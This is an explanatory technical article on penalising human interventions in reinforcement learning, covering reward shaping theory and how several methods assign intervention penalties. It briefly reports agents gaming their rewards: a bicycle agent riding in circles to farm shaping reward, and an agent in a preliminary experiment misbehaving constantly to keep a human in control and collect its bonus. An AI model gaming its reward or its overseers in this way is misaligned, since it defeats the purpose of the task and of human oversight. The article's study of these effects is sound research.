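# Penalising human interventions in reinforcement learning: when it preserves the optimal policy and when it fails

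## Rewards, optimal policies and a human who can step in

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting and receiving a numerical score for the results. Nobody tells the agent which action was correct. Instead, training shifts it towards whatever scores well over time. Researchers have used the method on robot arms, simulated cars and video games. The agent behaves badly early in training, which matters more on a road than in a game, so engineers often have a person supervise it with a brake pedal, a joystick or a stop button.

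A human who steps in thinks the agent was doing something wrong or was about to. A common way to use this information is to subtract a fixed amount from the agent's reward at each intervention. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) point out in *RLIF* that people often find it easier to detect a mistake than to correct it well. Their example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. It would be better for the car to learn to avoid such situations than to copy the braking. Penalising the intervention encourages the car to avoid them and does not require the driver to drive well.

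But the subtraction also changes the score that training maximises, so it may change which behaviour counts as best. We need a few definitions to state whether it does and whether it should.

### States, returns and optimal policies

A *state* s describes the agent's situation, and an *action* a is one of the choices available in that state. After each action, the environment makes a *transition* to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and the agent receives a *reward* r, which is a single number. The states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor (described next) together form a Markov decision process.

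The agent's objective is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets discounting by γ as assuming that the task ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, each extra step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%. All tasks here are episodic, meaning that a run ends when the agent reaches a terminal state and no reward arrives after that.

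A *policy* π is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its *value function* V_π(s) gives the expected return from state s for an agent that follows π. The *Q-function* Q_π(s,a) gives the expected return for an agent that takes action a first and follows π afterwards. An *optimal policy* π* has a value at least as high as that of any other policy, in every state. Its Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation,

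Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[ max_{a′} Q*(s′,a′) ],

where R(s,a) is the expected immediate reward and E averages over the possible next states. To act optimally, the agent picks the action with the largest Q* in whatever state it finds itself. Actions can tie, so a problem may have several optimal policies.

The choice of action in a state depends only on the order of the Q-values there. Lowering all of them by the same amount leaves the choice unchanged, but lowering only the best action's Q-value changes it if the reduction exceeds that action's lead over the second-best.

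An optimal policy depends on the problem, not on the learning algorithm. Changing the rewards or the transition probabilities creates a new problem, with its own Q* and optimal policies. Sometimes the new problem has exactly the same optimal policies as the old one, which is called *policy invariance*.

### Learning from somebody else's actions

The agent usually does not know the transition probabilities and has to estimate Q* from experience. Q-learning, a standard method, adjusts its estimate after each transition:

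Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ],

with η a small step size. The update does not depend on who chose a. This makes Q-learning an *off-policy* method, one that can learn about the best policy from data that a different policy produced, whether an older version of the agent or a human being. Off-policy methods commonly keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past transitions (s, a, r, s′) from which training draws samples repeatedly. The reuse saves effort, since the agent then needs fewer interactions with the environment, as *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains.

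The buffer has a further advantage when a human is sometimes in control, because it can store the human's actions too. *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) does this for a simulated car, keeping human and agent actions in one buffer with an extra entry in each record to show who was in control. Luo and colleagues also needed an off-policy algorithm, because their data mixed the agent's own attempts with human corrections of doubtful quality.

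When Q-learning stores a separate number for each state and action, its estimates converge to Q* as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Human oversight can undermine the first condition. If a human always steps in before a particular action takes effect, the buffer has no record of what that action would have led to, so the agent can learn little about the action beyond how the human responded to it.

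### Marking, stopping and taking over

Whether human involvement changes the transitions as well as the reward depends on how forcefully the human steps in. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Goecks, 2020) says a person can help a learner by demonstrating the task, intervening to prevent a catastrophe, or simply evaluating the policy's performance.

In *label-only oversight*, the human only evaluates. They mark a step as bad, the agent loses some reward, and the episode continues as it would have anyway. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) used an arrangement of this kind as a baseline in experiments with Atari games. After an initial phase in which a human blocked dangerous actions, the baseline agent was free to take them but received a large penalty each time. It caused far fewer catastrophes than an agent without any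 oversight, but the rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any of the three games.

In *stop oversight* the human ends the episode. Luo and colleagues describe a robot navigation system, which Kahn and colleagues built in 2020, that learned from stops: a model predicted the states in which a user would halt the robot, and the robot then avoided them. A stop has consequences even if nobody subtracts anything from the reward, because the agent loses whatever it would have collected in the rest of the episode. (In a task that charges the agent for every step it takes, the loss can be a gain. An early end then spares it the remaining charges.)

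*Takeover oversight* puts the human's action in place of the agent's. In the notation of *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation* (2018), the action that reaches the environment is

a_mix = g · a_ref + (1 − g) · a,

where a is the agent's action, a_ref the expert's, and g equals 1 if the expert steps in and 0 if not. The probability of stepping in depends on the state. The main scheme of Saunders and colleagues is also a takeover: the human swaps a catastrophic action for a safe one, and a penalty replaces the reward that the safe action would have earned.

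Saunders and colleagues observe that frequently replacing an agent's actions in effect changes the transition function of the game. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) give a small example in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. An agent moves about a grid with a goal worth +1 and pits of lava worth −200. When it tries to step into the lava, the human passes no action to the environment, reports to the agent that it is still on its old square, and gives it a reward of −200 or lower. The agent cannot tell that a person intervened, so its data look the same as if a wall blocked the way and hitting it carried that penalty. The agent therefore solves the problem of the grid with an overseer, and its solution may not suit the grid if the overseer is later removed.

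### A penalty beside the task reward, or in place of it

Most of these systems add the intervention penalty to a *task reward*, the reward the designer wrote before any human stepped in. Wu and colleagues gave their simulated car 10 for completing a manoeuvre and −10 for a collision, plus a smaller term for its speed or steering. They set the intervention penalty equal to the collision penalty. The 2018 navigation work also treats interventions as failures, because the expert prevents every collision and the agent can therefore learn to avoid collisions only by learning to avoid the expert's interventions.

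Designers who add a penalty have to choose its size carefully. *Res-HIL* (2026), a recent method for teaching robots dexterous manipulation, combines the penalty with a sparse (rarely given) task reward. It scales the penalty to the task reward so that the penalty does not overwhelm the signal for success, and applies it only to the first few interventions of each episode. In experiments on the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) found that as the penalty grew, the trained robot became safer but earned a lower return.

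RLIF, the method of Luo and colleagues, uses no task reward. The transition just before an intervention gets −1 and every other transition gets 0, so the agent learns to avoid interventions. The size of the penalty does not affect which policy is optimal, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Penalties of −1 and −100 therefore define the same optimum, though a learning algorithm may work better with one than the other. When the penalty is combined with a task reward, its size determines how much task success the optimal policy gives up to avoid an intervention, so changing the size can change which policy is optimal.

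The two designs also call for different tests. When the penalty is added to an existing reward, one can check whether the policies that were optimal before are still optimal. There is no original problem to compare with if the penalty is the only reward, so the test is how much the human's interventions reveal about the task. Luo and colleagues therefore assume that the human is more likely to step in when the agent acts badly.

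### Two routes to a goal

A small example shows the problem with an added penalty. An agent starts in state S and receives a reward of 10 when it reaches the goal G. All other moves give a reward of 0, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9. Moves are deterministic, and the agent cannot turn back. From S it can reach G through state N or by a longer route through L₁, L₂ and L₃.

| Route | Steps | Rewards, in order | Return from S |
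|---|---|---|---|
| S → N → G | 2 | 0, 10 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| S → L₁ → L₂ → L₃ → G | 4 | 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 |

Discounting starts with the second reward, so the 10 on the short route is multiplied by 0.9 only once. The optimal Q-values are Q*(S, go to N) = 9 and Q*(S, go to L₁) = 7.29, so the short route is optimal, by a margin of 1.71.

Suppose an overseer objects to N, the oversight is label-only, and the objection subtracts a penalty c from the agent's reward for moving into N. The short route then returns 9 − c, while the long one still returns 7.29. At c = 1 the short route returns 8, so the agent should still go through N. At c = 2 it returns 7, so the agent should take the long route. The optimal route changes at c = 1.71, the difference between the two routes' returns without the penalty.

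On the same map under stop oversight, the human ends the episode at N, so the short route never reaches G and returns −c. The long route has the higher return even when c = 0. Under takeover, which route is better depends on both c and where the human steers the agent next.

The numbers so far are enough to calculate which route is optimal after the penalty, but not whether that route is the right one. That depends on whether the task reward already includes what the human cares about.

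Suppose the designer's reward is accurate. For example, the agent might be a delivery robot and N a corridor that looks hazardous to a nervous supervisor but is safe, so a reward of 0 for entering it is correct. The short route is then the right one, and any c above 1.71 makes the robot worse at its job. In this case, the penalty should leave the optimal policy unchanged.

Or suppose that N is a hospital corridor where the robot gets in the way of trolleys, which the designer forgot about. Each passage does some harm h, in the same units as the reward, that the task reward leaves out. The true return of the short route is 9 − h, so the robot should go round if h exceeds 1.71. The penalty selects the right route whenever c and h are on the same side of 1.71, so it does not have to match the harm exactly. If h is above 1.71, a penalty that preserved the original optimal policy would fail at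 its purpose.

Both situations occur in the games that Saunders and colleagues used. In Pong, they defined a catastrophe as the agent's paddle going near the bottom of the screen. The ordinary score gives no incentive to avoid that region, so a penalty works only if it changes the optimal policy. In Road Runner, the catastrophe was dying on the first level. The score already gives the agent a reason to avoid this, but their unsupervised agents never became good enough to learn to avoid it. A penalty there only needs to help the agent learn sooner what it would eventually have learned from the score.

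## Potential-based reward shaping and what its guarantee covers

*Reward shaping* means adding an extra term F to the task reward so that the agent learns faster. As in Road Runner, the designer usually wants the agent to learn the same policy it would have learned from the task reward alone, only sooner, but some early bonuses changed the goal.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost none on the part that headed away.

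Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with simple arithmetic. Every move earns −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. The designer adds 3 to the reward for each move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back earns −1, so the pair earns 1, and an agent that repeats it for long enough collects more than the goal is worth. Subtracting 3 for every move in the wrong direction fixes this, because moving forward and back then earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as before the bonus.

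### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, put this remedy in a general form. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*. Any numbers will do. Then add to the task reward

F(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is *potential-based shaping*. In the bicycle example with γ = 1, Φ goes up by 3 with each position closer to the goal. The theorem has two halves:

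- **Sufficiency.** If F has this form, the shaped problem has exactly the same optimal policies as the original, whatever the transition probabilities and the task reward.
- **Necessity.** If no Φ gives F this form, then there exist transition probabilities and a task reward for which no optimal policy of the shaped problem is optimal in the original.

According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had already established a result similar to the first half in 1975.

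To prove sufficiency, follow the agent through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the discounted shaping terms:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on down the line. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps only the two ends remain:

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

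If the run never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero with γ^T, leaving only −Φ(s₀). (Runs that end need an extra condition, given below.) The agent's actions don't affect s₀, so shaping changes the return of every policy from s₀ by the same amount. This holds even when transitions are random, because the sum is −Φ(s₀) on every possible path and therefore on average.

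Applying this to an agent that starts in s, takes action a and then follows a policy π gives

Q′_π(s,a) = Q_π(s,a) − Φ(s),

where Q′ belongs to the shaped problem. The optimal Q-functions obey the same equation. Since Φ(s) does not depend on a, shaping lowers all the Q-values in a state by the same amount (or raises them, if Φ(s) is negative), and the choice of action stays as it was.

Potential-based shaping preserves the differences in value between actions as well as their order. As Klassen points out, the equation holds for every policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. A policy that falls 0.5 short of the best return in the original problem also falls 0.5 short in the shaped one. This matters because training often stops before the agent finds an optimal policy.

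The proof also explains why the circling stops. The discounted total of the shaping rewards reduces to the same end terms for every policy, so no policy can raise its return by going round again. Single moves around a loop can still earn a positive shaping reward, and Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against the common but inaccurate statement that a loop generates no shaping reward.

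### A penalty with a refund

On the map with two routes from S to G, suppose the designer wants to penalise the agent for entering N. A plain penalty of 10 lowers the short route's return from 9 to −1, which makes the long route better, with a return of 7.29.

The designer can apply the same penalty of 10 through a potential by setting Φ(N) = −10/0.9 (about −11.11) and Φ = 0 in every other state. The two moves of the short route then give the following rewards.

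| Move | Task reward | Shaping term F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| S → N | 0 | 0.9 × (−11.11) − 0 = −10 | −10 |
| N → G | 10 | 0.9 × 0 + 11.11 = 11.11 | 21.11 |

Entering N incurs a penalty of 10, as intended, but leaving it gives a reward of 11.11, called the *refund*. The refund is larger than the penalty because it arrives one step later, and discounting reduces it to exactly 10. The discounted shaping terms therefore add up to zero, and the short route returns −10 + 0.9 × 21.11 = 9, as before. The long route never enters N and still returns 7.29.

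The agent gets back 11.11 whichever way it leaves N. If it could also wait there, each step of waiting would add a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−11.11) + 11.11 = 1.11, and the discounted shaping rewards would still sum to zero.

The Q-values match the formula. The value of going from N to G rises from 10 to 10 + 11.11 = 21.11. The value of going from S to N stays at 9 because Φ(S) = 0.

For shaping to subtract a general amount c from the reward, the potential is set to −c/γ, and shaping later adds back c/γ. The usual intervention penalty subtracts c and never adds it back. This difference matters for the published proof that the penalty leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

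### What necessity does and does not rule out

A reward term that is not potential-based can still leave the optimal policy unchanged, as the two-route map shows, so the second half of the theorem does not mean that every such term changes it.

A plain penalty of 1 for entering N is not potential-based. The move from N to G carries no shaping and Φ(G) is 0, so Φ(N) would have to be 0. Applying the same reasoning backwards along the long route makes Φ zero at L₃, L₂, L₁ and S. The shaping term for entering N would then be 0, but the penalty requires it to be −1. Even so, the short route still returns 8 with this penalty and stays optimal.

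The theorem guarantees that the same penalty makes a worse policy optimal in some other task. Suppose the last move of the long route gives a reward of 12 instead of 10. Without the penalty, the short route returns 9 and the long route returns 8.75. The penalty lowers the short route's return to 8, so the long route now scores higher. However small the penalty, there is a task in which the best action leads by less than the penalty.

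For every F that is not potential-based, there exists a task whose optimum it changes, but F may not change the optimum of the designer's own task. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on feature selection, restates the theorem with the quantifiers "for every" and "there exists" written out. The abstract of Ng and colleagues' paper includes the same qualification, that other transformations may yield suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process).

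Knowing which moves are possible is generally not enough to make a term with no refund safe. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) fix a list of possible transitions, such as the moves that a building's walls allow. They show that only potential-based shaping terms preserve the optimal policies for every task reward and for all transition probabilities that respect the list, provided that whenever a state can lead to two different successors, there are two different actions that can lead to them. The two-route map meets this condition because the agent chooses between N and L₁. The penalty of 1 was harmless there because of the short route's lead of 1.71, which depends on the task reward as well as the map.

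A designer who knows the whole task can also use other reward changes. For fixed transition probabilities and a fixed discount factor, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) places potential-based shaping inside a larger class of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies. Only potential-based shaping shifts the return of every trajectory from a given state by the same constant. The designer can therefore use it without knowing the margins between actions, but has to check those margins before using any other term.

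The theorem also compares two problems with the same transitions, so it covers the term a designer adds to the reward but not changes to the transitions when a human stops the agent or acts in its place.

### The condition at the end of an episode

In a run that ends after T steps, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) does not vanish. It depends on the final state and the length of the run, and the agent's actions affect both, so the proof fails unless the term is removed.

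*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. From a state with potential 0, the agent can enter g₁ for a reward of 0 or g₂ for a reward of 100, so it should choose g₂. If Φ(g₁) = 1000 and Φ(g₂) = 10, the shaped reward is 1000γ for entering g₁ and 100 + 10γ for entering g₂. With γ = 0.9 these are 900 and 109, so the agent prefers g₁. It makes this mistake for every γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

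The same problem can arise with a single goal when the routes to it differ in length. On the two-route map, let Φ(G) = −20 and all other potentials be 0. The short route reaches G after two steps, so shaping lowers its return by 0.81 × 20 = 16.2, to −7.2. The long route reaches G after four steps, so shaping lowers its return by only 0.6561 × 20 = 13.12, to −5.83. The agent now takes the long route because the later penalty is discounted more.

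This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes the process never ends. An agent that reached G would then stay there and receive a shaping reward of γΦ(G) − Φ(G) at each step, which is 2 in this example. These rewards would add up to exactly what the agent lost on arrival, but the agent never receives them if the program ends the episode at G.

Grześ's solution is to set Φ = 0 at whatever state the run ends in. In the two-goal example, entering g₁ then yields 0 and entering g₂ yields 100, which are the correct rewards. He had earlier proposed dropping the shaping term from the last transition, but the potentials of the states just before the end can then cause the same distortion. The Φ = 0 rule also applies to time limits. If training cuts every run off after 250 steps, the state reached at step 250 counts as terminal for that run, but it can keep its ordinary potential in runs that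 pass through it.

If an overseer ends the episode at N and Φ(N) stays at −11.11, the agent receives the penalty of 10 but never the later reward that would offset it, so the shaping term acts as an ordinary penalty. If Φ(N) is set to 0 for that run, as the rule requires, the penalty disappears. A potential that follows this rule therefore cannot make being stopped any worse for the agent than losing the remaining rewards already does.

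### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but in Q-learning with a table of values it has the same effect on learning as changing the initial Q-values. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares a learner that receives the shaping term with one that receives no shaping but starts with the same table plus Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. Given the same experience, both make identical updates throughout training.

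The proof takes one line of algebra. Suppose that at some point the second learner's table still exceeds the first's by Φ(s) in every state. After a transition from s to s′ with task reward r, the second learner corrects its estimate in proportion to

r + γ[max_{a′} Q(s′,a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s,a) + Φ(s)],

where Q is the first learner's table. Rearranged, this is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max_{a′} Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a),

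which is exactly the first learner's correction, shaping term included. The gap between the tables therefore stays at Φ(s) for good. Nor does the gap affect behaviour under the usual ways of choosing actions. An agent may always take the action with the highest Q-value, or do so except for occasional random moves (ε-greedy selection), or choose at random with better odds for higher values (softmax). All of these depend only on the differences between Q-values within a state.

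Under the usual convergence conditions, tabular Q-learning reaches Q* from any starting values. So potential-based shaping can change how fast the agent learns and the order in which it tries actions, but not which policies are optimal.

The refund example shows how a potential can slow learning down. Let all Q-values start at 0 and let each update replace the old estimate completely (η = 1). On its first trip through N, the agent receives −10 and records −10 for going to N, because its estimate for the next move is still 0. It then receives 21.11 for moving from N to G and records that value for the move. Back at S in the next episode, it compares −10 for N with 0 for L₁ and takes the long route. The estimate for going to N rises to the correct value, −10 + 0.9 × 21.11 = 9, only after a random move sends the agent through N again, which may take a long time if random moves are rare.

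Wiewiora warns more generally that when the starting values lie below the optimal ones, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions just to find a goal for the first time. In deterministic environments, starting values that are too high keep that time polynomial. A badly chosen potential can therefore leave the optimal policy unchanged but make it impractical to learn.

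Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the equivalence holds for neural networks, where an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. The equivalence fails for potentials that change during training, although those potentials can still preserve the optimal policy.

### How the choice of potential affects speed

Ng and colleagues reported that potentials based on the distance to the goal or on subgoals can cut learning time substantially. The optimal value function V* seems to be the ideal potential. With this potential, every optimal action in a deterministic task has a shaped reward of 0 and every other action has a negative one, so the agent can immediately tell good actions from bad ones.

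Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that even this potential can fail to help. They tested it on a 25-by-25 grid that the agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite corner. When all Q-values started at −1 or at 1, the agent did not converge within 100,000 training steps. When they started at 0, the agent improved quickly but took much longer to settle, because it could not distinguish an optimal action from one it had never tried. Starting the Q-values at 0.01 solved that problem.

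If every Q-value starts at the same number Q₀, an action's value rises after its first trial only if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. For shaping to guide exploration, the shaped reward should be above this threshold for moves towards higher potential and below it for other moves. A constant task reward on each step, such as −1 for time spent, can put the shaped rewards for all moves on the same side of the threshold.

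Their remedy is to add the constant b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state. This adds b to the shaping reward of every move between such states without changing their ranking. Setting b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where Q₀ is the starting Q-value and r is the usual reward per step, cancels the effect of both. Multiplying the potential by a constant cannot have the same effect, because the moves into terminal states limit how large or small the potential may be.

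Müller and Kudenko tested starting values of −1, 0 and 1 on a grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. For each starting value, only the matching shift led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. The optimal policy was the same in every run, as the theorem guarantees, but most settings failed to reach it within the training budget.

With a reward of −1 per step, the matching shift was less dependable. Some runs converged very quickly and others not at all. This happened because the terminal-state condition requires terminal potentials to stay at 0. With γ = 0.95 and starting values of 0, the shift lowers every non-terminal potential by 20, so ending an episode anywhere adds an extra 20 to the reward. Some agents kept going back to the square where the time limit had once cut them off. In principle, enough random exploration would have corrected this, but the training runs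 were too short.

The shift also affected DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. In Mountain Car, a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and the agent receives a reward of -1 per step. The agent solved this task reliably only with shifts of b = 0 and b = 1, and b = 1, which offsets the step penalty, gave the best policies. In Cart Pole, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it keeps a pole upright. Shifts of zero or below led to faster learning and better policies than no shaping, but with any positive shift the agent hardly learned to balance the pole.

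Even a potential that ranks the states correctly can give misleading signals when progress comes in small steps. With γ = 0.9, moving from potential 9 to the better potential 9.5 gives a shaping term of 0.9 × 9.5 − 9 = −0.45. From 9, the potential has to rise by more than 1 for the term to be positive. Müller and Kudenko used exponentially growing potentials to reduce this problem. With a suitable shift, whether a move earns a positive signal then depends on the size of the improvement and not on the level it starts from.

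## How an intervention is turned into a penalty

A plain intervention penalty is not offset by later shaping terms, as it would be in potential-based shaping, so its designer has to choose carefully which step loses reward and how much.

Wu and colleagues use a simple rule. At each time step t the program records whether the human or the agent is in control, and the reward becomes

r_t + r_pen · [human in control at t and not at t−1],

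where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Only the onset of a takeover counts. If the human controls steps 3, 4, 5 and 8, the agent loses reward at steps 3 and 8. Wu and colleagues spare the rest of the takeover because the human is choosing the actions by then, so the states that follow are not ones the agent should learn to avoid.

Under this rule, a takeover incurs the same penalty whether it lasts one step or fifty, but the agent is penalised twice if a driver lets go for a moment and then takes the wheel again. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) state a different objective for robot manipulation, with a fixed penalty for every step at which a human intervenes. If a takeover counts as an intervention for as long as it lasts, a twenty-step takeover incurs twenty times the penalty of a one-step takeover. The agent then has a reason to prefer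 trouble that the human can fix quickly.

Wu and colleagues set r_pen to −10, the same as for a collision. Even a successful rescue is then worth less than zero at the moment of takeover, because the reward of 10 for completing the manoeuvre comes later and is discounted. But in one of their two driving tasks, the agent also loses the difference between its speed and a target of 5 metres per second at every 0.1-second step. By that formula, a stationary car loses 5 per step, so waiting for 0.2 seconds loses as much reward as an intervention.

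### The stored action is the human's

Wu and colleagues train two neural networks, as is common for continuous controls such as steering. The *critic* estimates the Q-function and the *actor* outputs an action. When a human takes over in state s_t, the program does the following:

1. It sends the human's action a_H to the car in place of the agent's.
2. It observes the task reward and the next state.
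3. It adds r_pen to the reward if this is the first step of the takeover.
4. It stores s_t, a_H, the reduced reward, the next state and a marker for human control in the replay buffer.

The agent's own action is not in the record. When training later draws the record, it moves the critic's estimate of Q(s_t, a_H) towards

r_t + r_pen + γ Q(s_{t+1}, π(s_{t+1})),

where π(s_{t+1}) is the action the actor would choose next. The critic therefore lowers the value of the correction, not of the action that provoked it.

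Suppose the agent is about to pull out in front of a lorry and the human brakes. If the learner kept its Q-values in a table, the penalty would lower the entry for braking but not the entry for pulling out, because the car never pulled out. Pulling out would then look better by comparison the next time the car reached that junction. In a neural network, lowering the estimate for one action also changes the estimates for similar ones, but nothing ensures that the estimate for pulling out falls as far as the estimate for braking.

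The actor also learns directly from human actions. Training adjusts the actor to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how far it is from what the designer wants. On records of the agent's own actions, the loss is minus the critic's estimate, so the actor moves towards actions with high estimates. On records of human actions, the loss is the squared distance between the actor's output and a_H, multiplied by a constant. This imitation loss moves the actor towards braking in the same state where the critic has just lowered its estimate for braking.

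The two signals can still work together. The record of the step before the takeover does contain the agent's action, and the critic's target for that step includes γ Q(s_t, π(s_t)). Once the actor has learned to brake in s_t, this term is the value of braking there, including the penalty, so the critic lowers its estimate for the action that led to s_t. Before the actor has learned to brake, the term is the value of pulling out, for which the critic has no direct evidence.

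The penalty also interferes with the method's main novelty, a rule for replaying useful human actions more often. A record's priority rises with the critic's error on it, and for human actions the rule adds exp[Q(s, a_H) − Q(s, π(s))], which is large when the critic rates the human's action above the agent's. If braking is better by 2, this term should be e², about 7.4. If the penalty lowers only the estimate for braking, the difference becomes −8 and the term is almost zero. Early in training, the critic's error has the opposite effect on priority, because the critic has not yet learned to predict the penalty. Only the first record of each takeover is affected, but it may well be the most instructive one.

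### Other places to put the penalty

In RLIF, Luo and colleagues avoid the problem of the stored action by putting the −1 penalty on the agent's last transition before the takeover, so the critic lowers the value of an action the agent took. The Bellman equation carries the penalty back to earlier actions. With γ = 0.9, an action three steps before the penalised one gets a value of −0.9³ ≈ −0.73 if it made the intervention unavoidable, and 0 if the agent could still have avoided the intervention afterwards.

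That calculation depends on the critic, which is inaccurate at the start of training. *Res-HIL* therefore penalises several earlier steps directly. It subtracts λ from the reward for the last step before an intervention, λρ from the step before that, then λρ², and so on for I steps. With the published settings of λ = 0.05, ρ = 0.6 and I = 3, the penalties are 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018. The penalty shrinks because earlier steps are less certain to have contributed to the intervention.

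Some of this penalty falls on steps that did no harm. A robot that lines up a peg correctly and then shoves it sideways is also penalised for lining it up. But the penalties for one intervention total only about 0.1, and only the first K = 2 interventions in an episode count, while the reward is 10 for success and −2 for failure. On the easiest task, a successful episode lasts about 19 steps, so with a discount factor of 0.97, finishing one step later lowers the return by about 0.17, more than an intervention does.

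In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2023), Peng, Mo and colleagues looked for a way to penalise the overridden action itself. A reward cannot do this, because the Q-learning update requires the next state, and an action that was never executed has none. They could instead give the human's actions a reward of +1, but this failed completely in a preliminary experiment. The agent could collect the reward by constantly misbehaving, which kept the human in control.

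PVP sets the values directly and uses no reward. At every step under human control, one loss pulls Q(s, a_H), the Q-value of the human's action, towards +1 and that of the agent's overridden action towards −1. A second loss applies the ordinary Q-learning update to all stored transitions with every reward set to 0, which spreads these values to states where nobody intervened. The critic can then assign a lower value to the overridden action than to the human's correction in the same state, which a penalty on the onset record does not achieve.

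Suppose the agent acts at steps 1 to 4 and the human takes over at step 5. The methods then apply these labels:

| Method | Step 2 (agent) | Step 3 (agent) | Step 4 (agent) | Step 5 (human) | Step 6 (human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, added to reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Luo and colleagues, whole reward | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| *Res-HIL*, added to reward | −0.018 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
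| Peng and colleagues, Q-value targets | none | none | none | +1 human's action, −1 agent's | +1 human's action, −1 agent's |

Peng and colleagues tested PVP with human participants. In the driving simulator MetaDrive, the trained agents reached their destination in 86% of test episodes after 40,000 training steps, about 14,600 of them controlled by people. The best of three earlier methods that learn from takeovers reached 47%. Without the second loss, PVP reached only 22%, so the labels need to spread beyond the states where people intervened.

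### Which step caused the intervention?

These placements all assume that the agent made its mistake at the takeover or just before it. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with eight people who supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, for about 200,000 steps in all. The team trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its Q-function to grade the learner's actions. Compared with the best available action, the learner's actions were about as good where people intervened as where they did not. Interventions instead followed a stretch in which the value of the robot's state had stopped rising or had started to fall.

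People in this study intervened because the robot was making no progress, not because it had just done something bad. A penalty on the last step therefore falls on an ordinary action, and the critic has to propagate the penalty back to the earlier steps that caused the trouble. Whether an action in a given state leads to an intervention may also depend on how long the robot has been stuck. The study had few participants and used a simulated robot, but its finding is a problem for any rule that looks at only one step.

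Teegavarapu and colleagues respond by giving the human's actions a small bonus in the same record that Wu and colleagues penalise. To stop the agent from seeking takeovers, they use two critics. One learns from the task reward alone and supplies the value of the next state for both. The other adds the bonus and guides the actor. The bonus thus raises the value of the human's action without raising the value of the steps that led to the takeover. When the team merged the two critics, success fell as the bonus grew. This separation would not work for a penalty, which has to reach the earlier steps for the agent to learn to avoid the takeover.

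Another approach is to find which steps before the takeover were bad. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, point out that a successful rescue makes the critic overvalue the bad steps before it, because the success reward flows back to them through the Bellman equation. Some of that credit is fair if the agent could have made the same recovery by itself. The researchers train a small model on 20 demonstrations to estimate task progress from camera images and the robot's position. If the estimate drops before a takeover, they lower the critic's targets from the drop until progress resumes or the human steps in.

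The size of this correction is the amount by which the critic's value for the agent's action exceeds its value for the human's action in the state where the takeover began. It is zero if the human's action already has the higher value. The full correction applies at the end of the faulty stretch, and about 5% of it applies at the start. On an insertion task with a real robot arm, removing the correction cut the success rate after 30 minutes of training from 90% to 60%.

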